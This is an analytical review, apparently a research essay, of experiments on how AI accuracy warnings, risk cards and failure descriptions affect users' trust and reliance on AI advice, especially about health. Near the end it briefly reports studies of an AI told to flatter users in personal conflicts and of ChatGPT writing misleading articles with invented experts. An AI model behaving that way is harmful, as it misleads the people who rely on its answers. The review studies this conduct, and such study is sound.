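Participants also gave their estimates at the end, so the estimates reflect everything they had seen rather than what they believed while deciding. The estimates cover only half of perceived risk, because nobody asked participants how serious an error would be. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy may still have mattered for individuals despite the mismatch between group averages. In the third experiment, people who considered the AI more accurate tended to follow more of its wrong recommendations (a correlation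 of 0.37, where 1 is perfect).

The message may have affected how closely people looked at the samples. Students who read no figure made more errors in the second block than in the first, while the other two groups stayed about the same. Vicente and Matute think the uninformed students came to rely on the AI more as the task went on, and those who read "20% wrong" remained cautious. A person who knows that an AI is wrong a fifth of the time may still not examine the sample on the screen.

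### A general warning instead of a number

The second experiment tested whether a warning needs to include a number. Its 198 participants, recruited online, all read that AI diagnostic systems can help reduce human error. Half of them also read that such systems "are not infallible", can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. This warning was a longer version of the one-line disclaimer, but it appeared once, on a separate screen before the task. The AI was now wrong about every sample with 60% dark cells.

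The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the 60/40 samples. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups of almost equal size.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
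| Third | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment (p = 0.005 across both phases). In the third, the same warning made hardly any difference while people had access to the AI, and the difference afterwards wasn't significant either.

Vicente and Matute still argue that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence in the third experiment, because unwarned people made significantly more errors in the second phase than people who had never had the AI, while warned people didn't. Like the argument about framing, this is flawed because it doesn't directly compare warned people with unwarned people. But the warned groups did better than the unwarned groups in the second phase of both experiments, by 14 and 9 points, so a modest lasting effect is plausible.

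The group without the AI also shows how much damage the advice did. Working alone, people misclassified 4% of the 60/40 samples, but with the AI they misclassified about a third. The AI did help with the 40/60 samples, which it now got right. People misclassified 13% of those alone and 5% or less with the AI. Adding up the error rates for every type of sample gives the total number of mistakes in the first phase, out of 60:

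- about 1.9 without the AI
- about 3.8 with the AI and the warning
- about 3.9 with the AI and no warning

The AI doubled people's errors, and the warning did almost nothing to prevent this.

The warning had little effect on beliefs. In the second experiment, 93% of warned participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, compared with 82% of unwarned participants. Among those who noticed errors, estimates of the error rate didn't differ significantly between the two groups (24.4% and 20.5%). In the third experiment, the estimates were 20% and 19.3%. Trust in healthcare AI was also nearly the same, at 6.2 and 6.3 on a nine-point scale.

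No experiment compared a percentage with a general warning. "20% wrong" lowered errors in the AI-assisted phase from 29% to 13%, while the general warning lowered them from 30% to 17% in one experiment and from 35% to 32% in the other. This comparison is rough because the participants and samples differed. It doesn't rule out that "20% wrong" works mainly by reminding people that the AI makes mistakes, in which case "10% wrong" would have worked about as well.

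Vicente and Matute also tested whether the seriousness of the AI's mistakes mattered, and found no significant overall effect in either experiment. Some participants saw an AI that declared healthy patients ill, and others saw one that missed patients with the disease. In the second experiment, unwarned participants failed to catch 35% of the false alarms and 24% of the missed cases, which would make sense if they thought it worse to miss a sick patient. But the participants weren't clinicians, so they may not have thought much about the consequences for imaginary patients.

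Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from this sort of advice. Vicente and colleagues (2025) gave 86 medical students a similar task, and those who had used the biased AI kept making its mistakes when they worked without it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians accepted the classifications despite having information that contradicted them. In one of the two experiments, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians didn't notice.

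### How to use a figure of 20%

The AI in the first experiment was wrong about 10 of the 60 samples:

10 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7%

The AI's recommendation was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and never wrong for the rest, so no individual sample had a 16.7% chance of a wrong recommendation.

Suppose a student takes "20% wrong" at face value and rejects a random fifth of the recommendations. On average, 2 of the 12 rejected recommendations will be wrong and 10 will be right. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting those 10 right recommendations produces 10 errors. The student makes another 8 errors by accepting the remaining wrong recommendations, for a total of 18. Accepting every recommendation would have produced only 10. A student who knew which samples the AI got wrong, as some training tries to teach, would make none.

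The percentage is more useful for deciding whom to believe in a disagreement. Suppose a student working alone is wrong about 4% of samples, as people without the AI were about the 60/40 samples, and assumes that the AI makes its mistakes independently. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the student are

(96% × 20%) ÷ (4% × 80%) = 6

so the student should keep their own answer. This is good advice for the task, and it takes only a rough idea of both error rates.

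The patient on warfarin is in the opposite position. Someone who can only guess whether ibuprofen is safe will be right half the time, while the assistant is wrong 4% of the time. If they disagree, the odds in favour of the patient are

(50% × 4%) ÷ (50% × 96%) ≈ 0.04

An assistant with a 4% error rate is 24 times as likely to be right as wrong. That is a good reason for a patient to prefer its answer to a guess, but not to skip calling a pharmacist.

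Accuracy figures don't always make people more cautious. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites several earlier studies of decision aids in which information about accuracy could increase reliance. Users' prior expectations may help to explain this. A 4% error rate should lower reliance among people who expected fewer errors and raise it among people who expected more.

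### Stated and observed accuracy

Researchers have usually studied accuracy statements with simpler systems than chatbots. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deceptive writing with a model's help. They accepted its predictions about as often when told it was about 87% accurate as when shown a heatmap highlighting the words that influenced it. Even a heatmap with random highlighting increased acceptance, so people may have responded partly to the appearance of evidence. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports that guidelines and an accuracy statement didn't significantly increase trust in the same kind of task.

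People also learn about a system's accuracy by using it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%. Trust depended more on accuracy than on how faithfully the explanations reflected the classifier's behavior. Also in 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and that the effect of the stated figure could depend on the accuracy people then observed.

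*Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI decision aid in their work. Before they had used the tool, the way it presented its uncertainty affected their trust in it. Later, their reliance depended on how accurate they thought its estimates had been, and their trust scores had no significant effect. A warning on the first day might therefore matter less as users gain experience.

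People who see an AI make errors don't necessarily take into account which tasks it failed at, though. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI diagram-making tool after seeing it fail once, $0.24 after three failures, and $0.21 after five. But the bids differed by only one or two cents depending on whether the tool had failed at easy or hard tasks.

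With medical advice, users may not observe the errors at all. The students in Vicente and Matute's experiments knew the rule for classifying samples, so they could catch the AI's mistakes. A patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin and doesn't bleed will probably conclude that the assistant was right. Even a patient who could recognise every wrong answer might have to wait for one. With an error rate of 4%, and if errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 right answers in a row is

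0.96²⁰ ≈ 44%

A stated error rate is most valuable in such cases, because experience is too slow or too misleading to replace it.

### Why a chatbot has no single error rate

Vicente and Matute could calculate their AI's exact error rate because it had one task and a fixed set of samples. A chatbot answers questions about anything, so its measured error rate depends on which questions the company tests and what the company counts as success.

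Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three variations. The five best models' scores depended heavily on the standard:

| What counts as success | Score of the five best models |
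|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Success at least once across a family's attempts | 100% |
| Consistent success across repeated attempts and variations | 86% on average |

The same models therefore have an error rate of 2% to 4%, zero or 14%, depending on the measure. The single-try figure seems the most relevant to someone who asks a question once. A hospital that wants an assistant to answer the same question from thousands of patients would care more about consistency. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the strictest standard 92.4% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

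These figures don't show how often a chatbot will be wrong about ordinary questions either. Kelly and colleagues built the test from original questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four attempts, which raises the error rate. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who types a question about medication might see a very different rate.

Tests contain errors of their own. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which had flaws such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. As a result, the benchmarks substantially understated what the models could do. Suppose that an assistant gets 2% of medication questions wrong and that the graders also mark 2% of its right answers as wrong. If they catch all the real errors, the measured error rate is

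2% + (98% × 2%) ≈ 4%

Half of the errors counted in the warning would then be the graders' mistakes. With a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the same graders would add only 1.4 percentage points to the figure. So as models improve, flaws in the test account for a larger share of the stated error rate.

A company that publishes an error percentage must decide which errors to count. A misspelled drug name and a fatal dose could each count as one wrong answer. The percentage may leave out errors that arise in conversation, for example because a patient doesn't mention taking warfarin. It also becomes outdated when the company replaces the model.

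An inaccurate warning can do harm. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which people who read an explicit warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. Separate error rates for each type of question would be more accurate, for example "In our October test, this version gave unsafe answers to 4% of questions about combining medicines." But a company would need hundreds of figures to cover everything people ask, and would have to show users the one that applies to their question when they need it.

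### Percentages and frequencies

A company could also write "1 in 25 answers" instead of "4% of answers". The frequency is slightly more concrete because readers can picture 25 answers, one of them wrong. Under the format-distance hypothesis, this should make an error seem more likely.

Some evidence of this comes from psychiatry. In an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), clinicians judged whether a psychiatric hospital should discharge a patient. When they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The researchers suggested that the frequency made clinicians picture violent patients, whereas the percentage gave them a milder image. As with cigarette warnings, the wording may have affected their emotions rather than their estimates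 of the likelihood, since both groups had read the same probability.

None of the experiments on AI users described here compared frequencies, such as "1 in 5 recommendations is wrong", with percentages, such as "20% wrong". Vicente and Matute used only percentages.

Frequencies make it clearer what the figure counts. A careless reader could take "4% wrong" to mean that each answer is 4% inaccurate, rather than that 4% of answers contain an error. "1 in 25 answers" rules out that misreading. Frequencies are also easier to add and compare if they refer to the same total. For example, readers can easily see that "8 of 100 answers about drug interactions" is worse than "3 of 100 answers about doses".

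Error rates written as "1 in X" become confusing when the totals differ. A rate of 1 in 40 is lower than 1 in 25, but a reader who notices only the larger number may think the opposite. A company comparing error rates for several kinds of question should therefore use the same total for all of them, or use percentages.

The period a warning covers could matter more than its format. If 4% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, a patient who asks 20 medication questions a year has a 56% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. "More likely than not, you will get a wrong answer this year" describes the same assistant as "4% of answers are wrong". The yearly warning sounds much more alarming but is no more help in deciding which of the 20 answers to check.

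### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The European Union will require some companies to disclose how accurate their AI systems are. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. Providers must supply instructions that state the accuracy they have tested and that users can expect, and the metrics they used. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

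These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by EU product law

Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. By contrast, the Act's transparency rules that apply regardless of risk class took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

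Article 13 doesn't specify whether a provider should state the share of right answers or of wrong ones. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to present accuracy clearly and without misleading statements, but doesn't settle the wording either. The provider of an AI like the one in Vicente and Matute's first experiment could write "83% accurate". If the provider knew that the AI was less accurate on the 40/60 samples, it would also have to disclose that, which would help a clinician far more than changing "83% accurate" to "17% wrong".

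The instructions are for "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use a system in their work. If a hospital receives detailed accuracy figures for a high-risk diagnostic tool, Article 13 doesn't require anyone to show them to patients. The article also doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot merely because someone asks it a medical question.

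## Risk cards that show example conversations

A company that can't give users a meaningful error rate could show them an example of a bad answer instead. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on 500 US adults, after preregistering their hypotheses and methods. Some participants saw only a one-line disclaimer, while the rest read a series of cards showing an AI giving inappropriate answers about health.

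### What participants saw

Each card contained the name of a risk, a brief explanation, an example conversation about health, and the reason the AI's answer might be inappropriate. In one example, a user says that they and their partner are thinking about starting a family, and asks how to prepare. The AI gives advice for "you and your husband", although the user hasn't mentioned a husband.

Zhou and colleagues adapted that example from an invented dialogue in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which lists 21 risks of the type of AI behind ChatGPT. In the original, the user asks what a family is, and the AI answers that it is a man and a woman who marry and have children. Zhou and colleagues made the conversation about health but kept the same risk, that an AI may exclude people who don't fit a social norm.

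The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups:

- no cards, only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window
- general cards, based on Weidinger and colleagues' list
- health-specific cards
- general cards, preceded by cards on how language models work
- health-specific cards, preceded by cards on how language models work

The health-specific cards came from *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (2024), an earlier project led by Zhou. It identified 11 risks from discussions with ten public health professionals and ten people who had looked for information about vaccines, opioid addiction or partner violence. The cards on how language models work explained, for instance, that the models generate text from probabilities and that users can't easily trace the text's sources.

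Next, all participants went through the same five conversations in a simulated chatbot, clicking "Send" and watching the answers appear. The conversations were about understanding a blood test that suggested pre-diabetes, feeling low for months, being lonely after moving to a new city, having knee pain from arthritis, and eating badly in the evenings when tired.

ChatGPT wrote the answers in January 2026, and the researchers didn't edit them. They seem sensible. The one on pre-diabetes explained the term and advised the user to discuss the result with their doctor. People in the card groups therefore read examples of bad answers and then five decent ones before they rated the AI. The decent answers may have restored some of their trust. Because all five were decent, no one had to decide whether to follow bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether the cards helped people recognise it.

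Zhou and colleagues measured three things:

- **Trust:** the average rating, from 1 to 5, of 11 statements about the AI's competence, honesty and concern for users, and about participants' willingness to rely on it, give it personal information and follow its advice.
- **Relative trust:** how comfortable people would feel using AI for each of the five kinds of task, minus how comfortable they would feel using a traditional search engine.
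- **Confidence:** a single question about how confident people were in deciding when and whether to use AI for health information.

### Less trust, but no more confidence

People who had read cards trusted AI less than people who had seen only the disclaimer. Their average score was 2.73, slightly below the middle of the scale, compared with 3.13, slightly above it. The cards lowered scores on all four parts of the trust measure. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d.

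| Comparison | Trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the disclaimer | −0.45 | −0.14 |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general ones | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| With cards on how language models work, compared with without | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Only the first two effects on trust were significant. But the estimates for health-specific risks and for explanations of how AI works are too close to show that only the risks matter. The explanations could plausibly have a small effect, since the main test of them gave p = 0.071 and a second gave p = 0.046.

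The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 versus 3.97), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This result is disappointing only if more confidence would have been better. Someone who is certain that an assistant can be trusted on any medication question should become less certain, while others may have started out too hesitant. If the cards had corrected both groups, average confidence might not have changed. The question measures how sure people feel about their decisions, but the experiment included no decisions that could show whether that confidence was justified.

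### Differences between health tasks

The cards also reduced people's preference for AI over search engines, but not significantly for every task.

| Task | Effect of the cards on relative trust (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
| Help with living with a condition | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Therapeutic mental health support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | −0.11 | 0.441 |
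| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | 0.596 |

The results for medical questions and living with a condition would remain significant even under a strict correction for five tests, which requires p < 0.01. But the estimate for mental health support is nearly as large, and the confidence interval for lifestyle advice (−0.30 to 0.09) includes effects as big as the one for medical questions. Without a direct comparison between tasks, we can't be sure that the cards had a larger effect for some tasks than for others.

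If the pattern is real, it is encouraging, because a good warning would make people warier of AI advice on medical questions than on what to have for dinner.

Companionship was the only task for which people in every group preferred AI to search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value AI companions for being immediately available and not judging them, qualities that are easier to notice than the risks on the cards. The comparison with search may also have hidden a change. A lonely person who has become less comfortable talking to an AI won't necessarily prefer search. The score is the difference between two ratings, so it can stay the same if both fall by the same amount.

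### The effect of AI literacy

Before the experiment, participants answered two questions about language models, which gave each an AI literacy score of 0, 1 or 2 (average 1.08). In the disclaimer group, people with low scores trusted AI most and were most confident about when to rely on it.

The cards reduced trust more among people with low scores. Each additional right answer made the effect on trust about 0.31 points less negative and the effect on confidence about 0.42 points more positive. Combining these estimates with the average effects gives a rough idea of what the cards did at each level. For trust, the calculation is

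−0.40 + 0.31 × (score − 1.08)

| AI literacy score | Estimated change in trust | Estimated change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | −0.57 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.27 |

There may therefore have been no average effect on confidence because confidence fell among people who knew little about AI and rose among people who knew more.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective because they brought the trust of people with low literacy scores closer to that of people with high scores. That assumes the people with high scores had about the right amount of trust, which nobody checked. One of the two literacy questions, on how to treat information from a language model when working on an assignment, also comes close to measuring trust itself. Two of its four possible answers described the model as more trustworthy than the internet. The right answer was presumably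 that the model isn't necessarily more trustworthy and that one should cross-check. People who trusted AI a lot were more likely to get this wrong, so some of the link between low literacy and high trust may come from the wording of the question.

These analyses were exploratory. The researchers report ten tests of whether a personal characteristic changed the effect of the cards, and three were significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in every 20 tests. The link between literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) remains significant after a correction for ten tests, but the link between literacy and trust (p = 0.033) does not. The third result, that the cards reduced confidence more among people who don't enjoy thinking hard (p = 0.019), also loses significance.

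### How readers interpreted the examples

After each set of cards, participants wrote a short comment. Zhou and colleagues analysed 570 of these comments, from 383 people. They didn't count how common each reaction was, but the comments show several ways an example can succeed or fail.

Some readers already knew that AI makes mistakes but hadn't realised what the mistakes look like. One was surprised at how convincingly an AI could present wrong information as fact. Another said that some of the answers on the cards had seemed fine until they read the explanation of the problem.

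That second comment suggests that an example may not work without an explanation. In the focus groups for the health-specific list of risks, participants saw an AI's answer about long-term opioid use for chronic pain that emphasised the benefits and played down the dangers. An expert considered it perhaps the most positive description of the subject she had ever seen, but none of the four members of the public who discussed opioids objected. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found something similar in experiments with repeated conversations. Unless participants learned the right answers afterwards, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. A patient who sees a cheerful "yes" to ibuprofen on a card will learn nothing from it unless the card also explains that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause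 serious bleeding.

Other readers drew false conclusions. One saw an AI mention a user's age and inferred that it was secretly collecting data. Another took an example about privacy to mean that the AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records". Both readers probably saw more risk afterward, but of things the cards hadn't shown. If an experiment measured only perceived risk, these misunderstandings would look like successes. A percentage can also mislead, but it gives readers fewer details that they could mistake for a new danger.

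A third reaction was to dismiss the examples as unrealistic. "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used," one participant wrote. Another thought their own assistant was better because they paid $20 a month for it.

Such doubts are reasonable, at least about the general cards. Weidinger and colleagues describe their dialogues as fictitious, and they wrote their report between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Someone using an assistant in 2026 might suspect it would give a better answer. Participants raised similar objections to the cards on how language models work. One pointed out that AI sometimes gives its sources, and another that it can refer to earlier messages. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* had itself marked some of its claims, including that models handle each prompt in isolation, as not applying to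 every product. Readers who notice one outdated statement have reason to doubt the rest.

Real examples might be harder to dismiss. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), which proposed an earlier card format for people who evaluate language models, recommends using real exchanges where possible but not naming the model. Leaving out the name makes sense for evaluators, who want to know what can go wrong with language models in general, but in a warning it lets users assume that the bad answer came from a worse assistant than theirs. A developer could avoid this by showing a mistake its own product made, along with the date, but would have to replace the example once a new version stopped making that mistake.

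Even readers who believed the examples didn't always apply them to themselves. One worried about other people but not about themselves, because they were "aware of the risks in my own use". Psychologists call this the third-person effect. It is a problem for the format-distance hypothesis, because these readers could picture the harm clearly but imagined it happening to someone else.

### What the experiment can't separate

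The examples may not have caused the fall in trust. Every card contained an example, and no group read the same names and explanations without one, so the explanations alone might have lowered trust just as much.

The card groups also had to rate the cards and write about them, which could itself have made them think harder about AI's faults. The researchers didn't reveal the purpose of the study, but someone who has just rated the importance of a series of AI risks can probably guess that they are supposed to trust AI less.

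The comparison between health-specific and general cards avoids most of these problems, because both groups did the same kind of work. But it doesn't test concreteness either, since both sets of cards used health examples. The cards differed in the risks they described. Weidinger and colleagues' list includes cyberattacks and the environmental cost of AI, which have little to do with whether an assistant gives good medical advice. The simplest explanation for the extra fall in trust is that people react more to risks that are relevant to the question they are asked afterwards.

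Many of the health-specific risks are also about things other than wrong answers, such as weaker trust between patients and doctors, unclear regulation and leaks of private information. Two of the 11 trust statements are about willingness to give an AI personal information, so a card about privacy could lower the trust score without changing anyone's opinion of the AI's accuracy. Privacy can't explain the whole effect, because people also became less willing to follow the AI's advice.

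The experiment had no error-rate statement, so it can't show whether an example works better than a percentage. Zhou and colleagues also didn't ask participants how likely or how serious they thought harm from AI advice would be. The cards may well have raised perceived risk, but a fall in trust isn't evidence that they did, because someone could come to see an AI as less honest, or less interested in their well-being, without changing their estimate of how often it is wrong.

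Risk cards would suit the fair test described earlier. Participants could all read the same card about medication errors, except for one part that would be either an example conversation, an error rate or a general statement. They could then decide whether to follow each of several AI answers, some of them wrong.

### Whether less trust changes what people do

Other experiments have measured what Zhou and colleagues left out, though with different warnings. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had people read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a passage about why AI can be unreliable. In the second of the two experiments, with 620 participants, this passage included examples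 of what AI makes up, such as statistics, quotes and research by fake experts. The article contained the same kinds of fabrication, including an invented professor's findings from an invented conference.

In both experiments, the passage lowered general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence, even when readers had just learned about the tricks. It may have had a small effect in the second experiment (d = 0.25, p = 0.071). Telling people after they had read the article that some of its arguments were misleading had an effect of 0.36, which wasn't significantly different from the passage's effect. People who received both the passage and this later warning agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never seen the misleading article.

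Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who have become suspicious of AI may still not know enough about the subject to find the flaws in what it writes. People who read risk cards could have the same problem. A card explains the error in its example, but the patient on warfarin also needs to know what is wrong with the answer they receive.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery instead of factual errors. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with an AI instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings reduced several kinds of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard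 deviations, but neither significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The contrast is weaker than the title implies. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, nearly as much as they reduced trust in the AI's performance (0.11). The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the confidence intervals for this belief extend to about 0.2, so they don't rule out an effect that large. The evidence on repairing the relationship is clearer, because the data make a benefit of more than about 0.09 unlikely for the warning that mentioned harm.

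These results show that a fall in trust isn't enough to conclude that people will act differently, so behaviour has to be measured directly. Risk cards could still change behaviour, since they had a larger effect on trust than the banners did and neither experiment used example conversations.

Seeing an AI fail first-hand does seem to change behaviour. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, the experiment in which people bid to use a diagram-making tool, exposed its 577 participants to error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. Those who saw more errors used the tool less. Risk cards may not have the same effect, because a faulty diagram is easy to recognise and spoils the user's own task, whereas a card describes a stranger's problem with an AI the reader may not use.

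### Disclosing the context instead of the probability

Zhou and colleagues also argue more generally for cards like theirs, because a company can tell users where harm is likely to arise even if no one can reliably say how often a prompt leads to it. Experts in health communication recommend telling people the absolute size of a risk and which action leads to which consequence. This is possible when people have a limited set of options and researchers can count the outcomes, but people can ask an AI about anything, and its answers vary.

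They are right about individual prompts, but researchers can estimate error rates for whole categories of questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer. About one conversation in five contained a high-risk answer. The share was between 33% and 48% for questions about symptoms and medical conditions, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. A company with figures like these could tell users which kinds of health questions are riskiest to ask, not only that AI makes mistakes about health.

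The figures depend heavily on the method, though. When the model that rated the answers also had access to what users had revealed in earlier conversations, the share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice on fasting, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The ranking of topics also changed, with fitness moving from among the safest to among the riskiest once the ratings took users' health problems into account. This complicates the argument about context, because a company has to get the ranking right to show users where harm is likely, even if it publishes no figures.

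Error rates also differ between AI systems. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A warning about "AI" in general would be far too alarming for some of these systems or far too reassuring for others.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something important. In example conversations, omissions are harder for readers to spot than errors such as a wrong dose, because the missing test or question doesn't appear on the card. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen without asking about other medicines, the answer may look good, and readers will need the card's explanation to see what is wrong.

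Even an accurate figure can soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health answers with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The company doesn't give the rate itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.03%. The same fall would cut the 4% in the warfarin example to about 1.2%, and a two-month-old warning would overstate the risk more than threefold. On the earlier assumptions, checking a medication answer would still be worthwhile, but only just. OpenAI's monitoring also shows that a company can track errors in real conversations, at least by its own definition of an error.

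The argument for including context on a risk card is strongest when the aim is to show how serious errors are rather than how often they happen, because a card can show the harm a mistake would cause without giving an error rate.

"Health" is too broad a context for that, because it includes both the warfarin question and the question of what to eat when tired. A card about an assistant that ignored a user's other medicines would show the patient what to mention and what to check. The card about "you and your husband" also shows an AI answering a health question, but it wouldn't help the patient decide whether to take the ibuprofen.

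## Teaching users where an AI system fails

An example can help with later questions only if readers can tell which questions it applies to. Someone who reads about the patient on warfarin might conclude that the assistant is wrong about mixing warfarin with ibuprofen, about combining medicines, about health or about everything. The story fits all of these conclusions, and each would lead to different behaviour. A failure description names the kind of question affected, so readers don't have to guess. Researchers have tested such descriptions and looked for examples that lead people to the right conclusion without one.

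### Failure descriptions beside the answers

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested failure descriptions on 225 people recruited online. Each participant spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw the answers of an AI that was supposedly 90% accurate, and the rest saw that AI's answers along with descriptions of its failures.

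The researchers invented the AI's answers so that its mistakes came in clusters. It got 1 of 20 ordinary questions wrong, 3 of 5 in one problem group and 4 of 5 in another. For the hotel reviews, the problem groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, one problem group was a pair of similar woodpeckers. The description appeared beside every question from a problem group, for example "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so users didn't have to remember or recognise the pattern.

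People who had the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without descriptions. In the satellite task, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so a less accurate AI could do little to improve their accuracy.

The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six problem groups, the woodpeckers. The AI made people worse at telling these birds apart, and the descriptions undid that damage. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits in the other five problem groups.

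For the fake reviews, Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet a review is either real or fake, so someone who reads that the AI is 20% accurate should choose the opposite answer. A person who reversed the AI's answers in both problem groups and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right:

19 + 3 + 4 = 26, or 87%

Even with the descriptions, the average participant scored below the 73% they would have gotten by accepting every answer. People evidently need to be told what to do about a failure as well as where it occurs.

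There was no sign that the descriptions put people off the AI's good answers. Cabrera and colleagues go further, concluding that the descriptions made people rely on the AI more for ordinary questions, where it was usually right. That would mean a specific warning needn't make people wary of everything. But on those questions, the only significant differences were in comparisons with people who had no AI. The descriptions didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI either.

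In their review of AI errors, Blanchard and colleagues overstate this experiment's results when they report better error checking and more appropriate reliance in all three tasks. They also note that none of the 18 studies they reviewed compared a type of content where errors are common with one where errors are rare. Researchers have therefore assumed, but not shown, that people become more careful when they recognise an error-prone subject.

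### Learning a rule from examples

A label beside the answer works only if the software can recognise when a user asks a question the AI is likely to get wrong. Otherwise, users have to learn which kinds of questions these are. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach users this with a small set of examples.

To choose them, they assumed that people treat a new question like similar ones they remember. In their model, the lesson of an example zᵢ covers a new question z if

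K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ

Here K measures how similar the two questions are, and γᵢ is the similarity the learner requires. If several examples are similar enough, the learner takes a vote among them, weighted by similarity. If none is, the learner falls back on existing habits. A reader who sets γ too high applies the warfarin story only to warfarin and ibuprofen, while one who sets it too low applies it to all of medicine.

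An algorithm then adds examples one at a time, picking the one that would most reduce the joint errors of the learner and the AI. It can also require each example to cover only questions where trusting the AI is the best choice, or only questions where it isn't. In a simulation with 30 examples, learners who used the right thresholds were 6.4 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy. With random errors in the thresholds, the gap was 9.7 points, compared with 16.7 without any teaching. In theory, people can therefore benefit from examples even if they generalise from them only roughly correctly.

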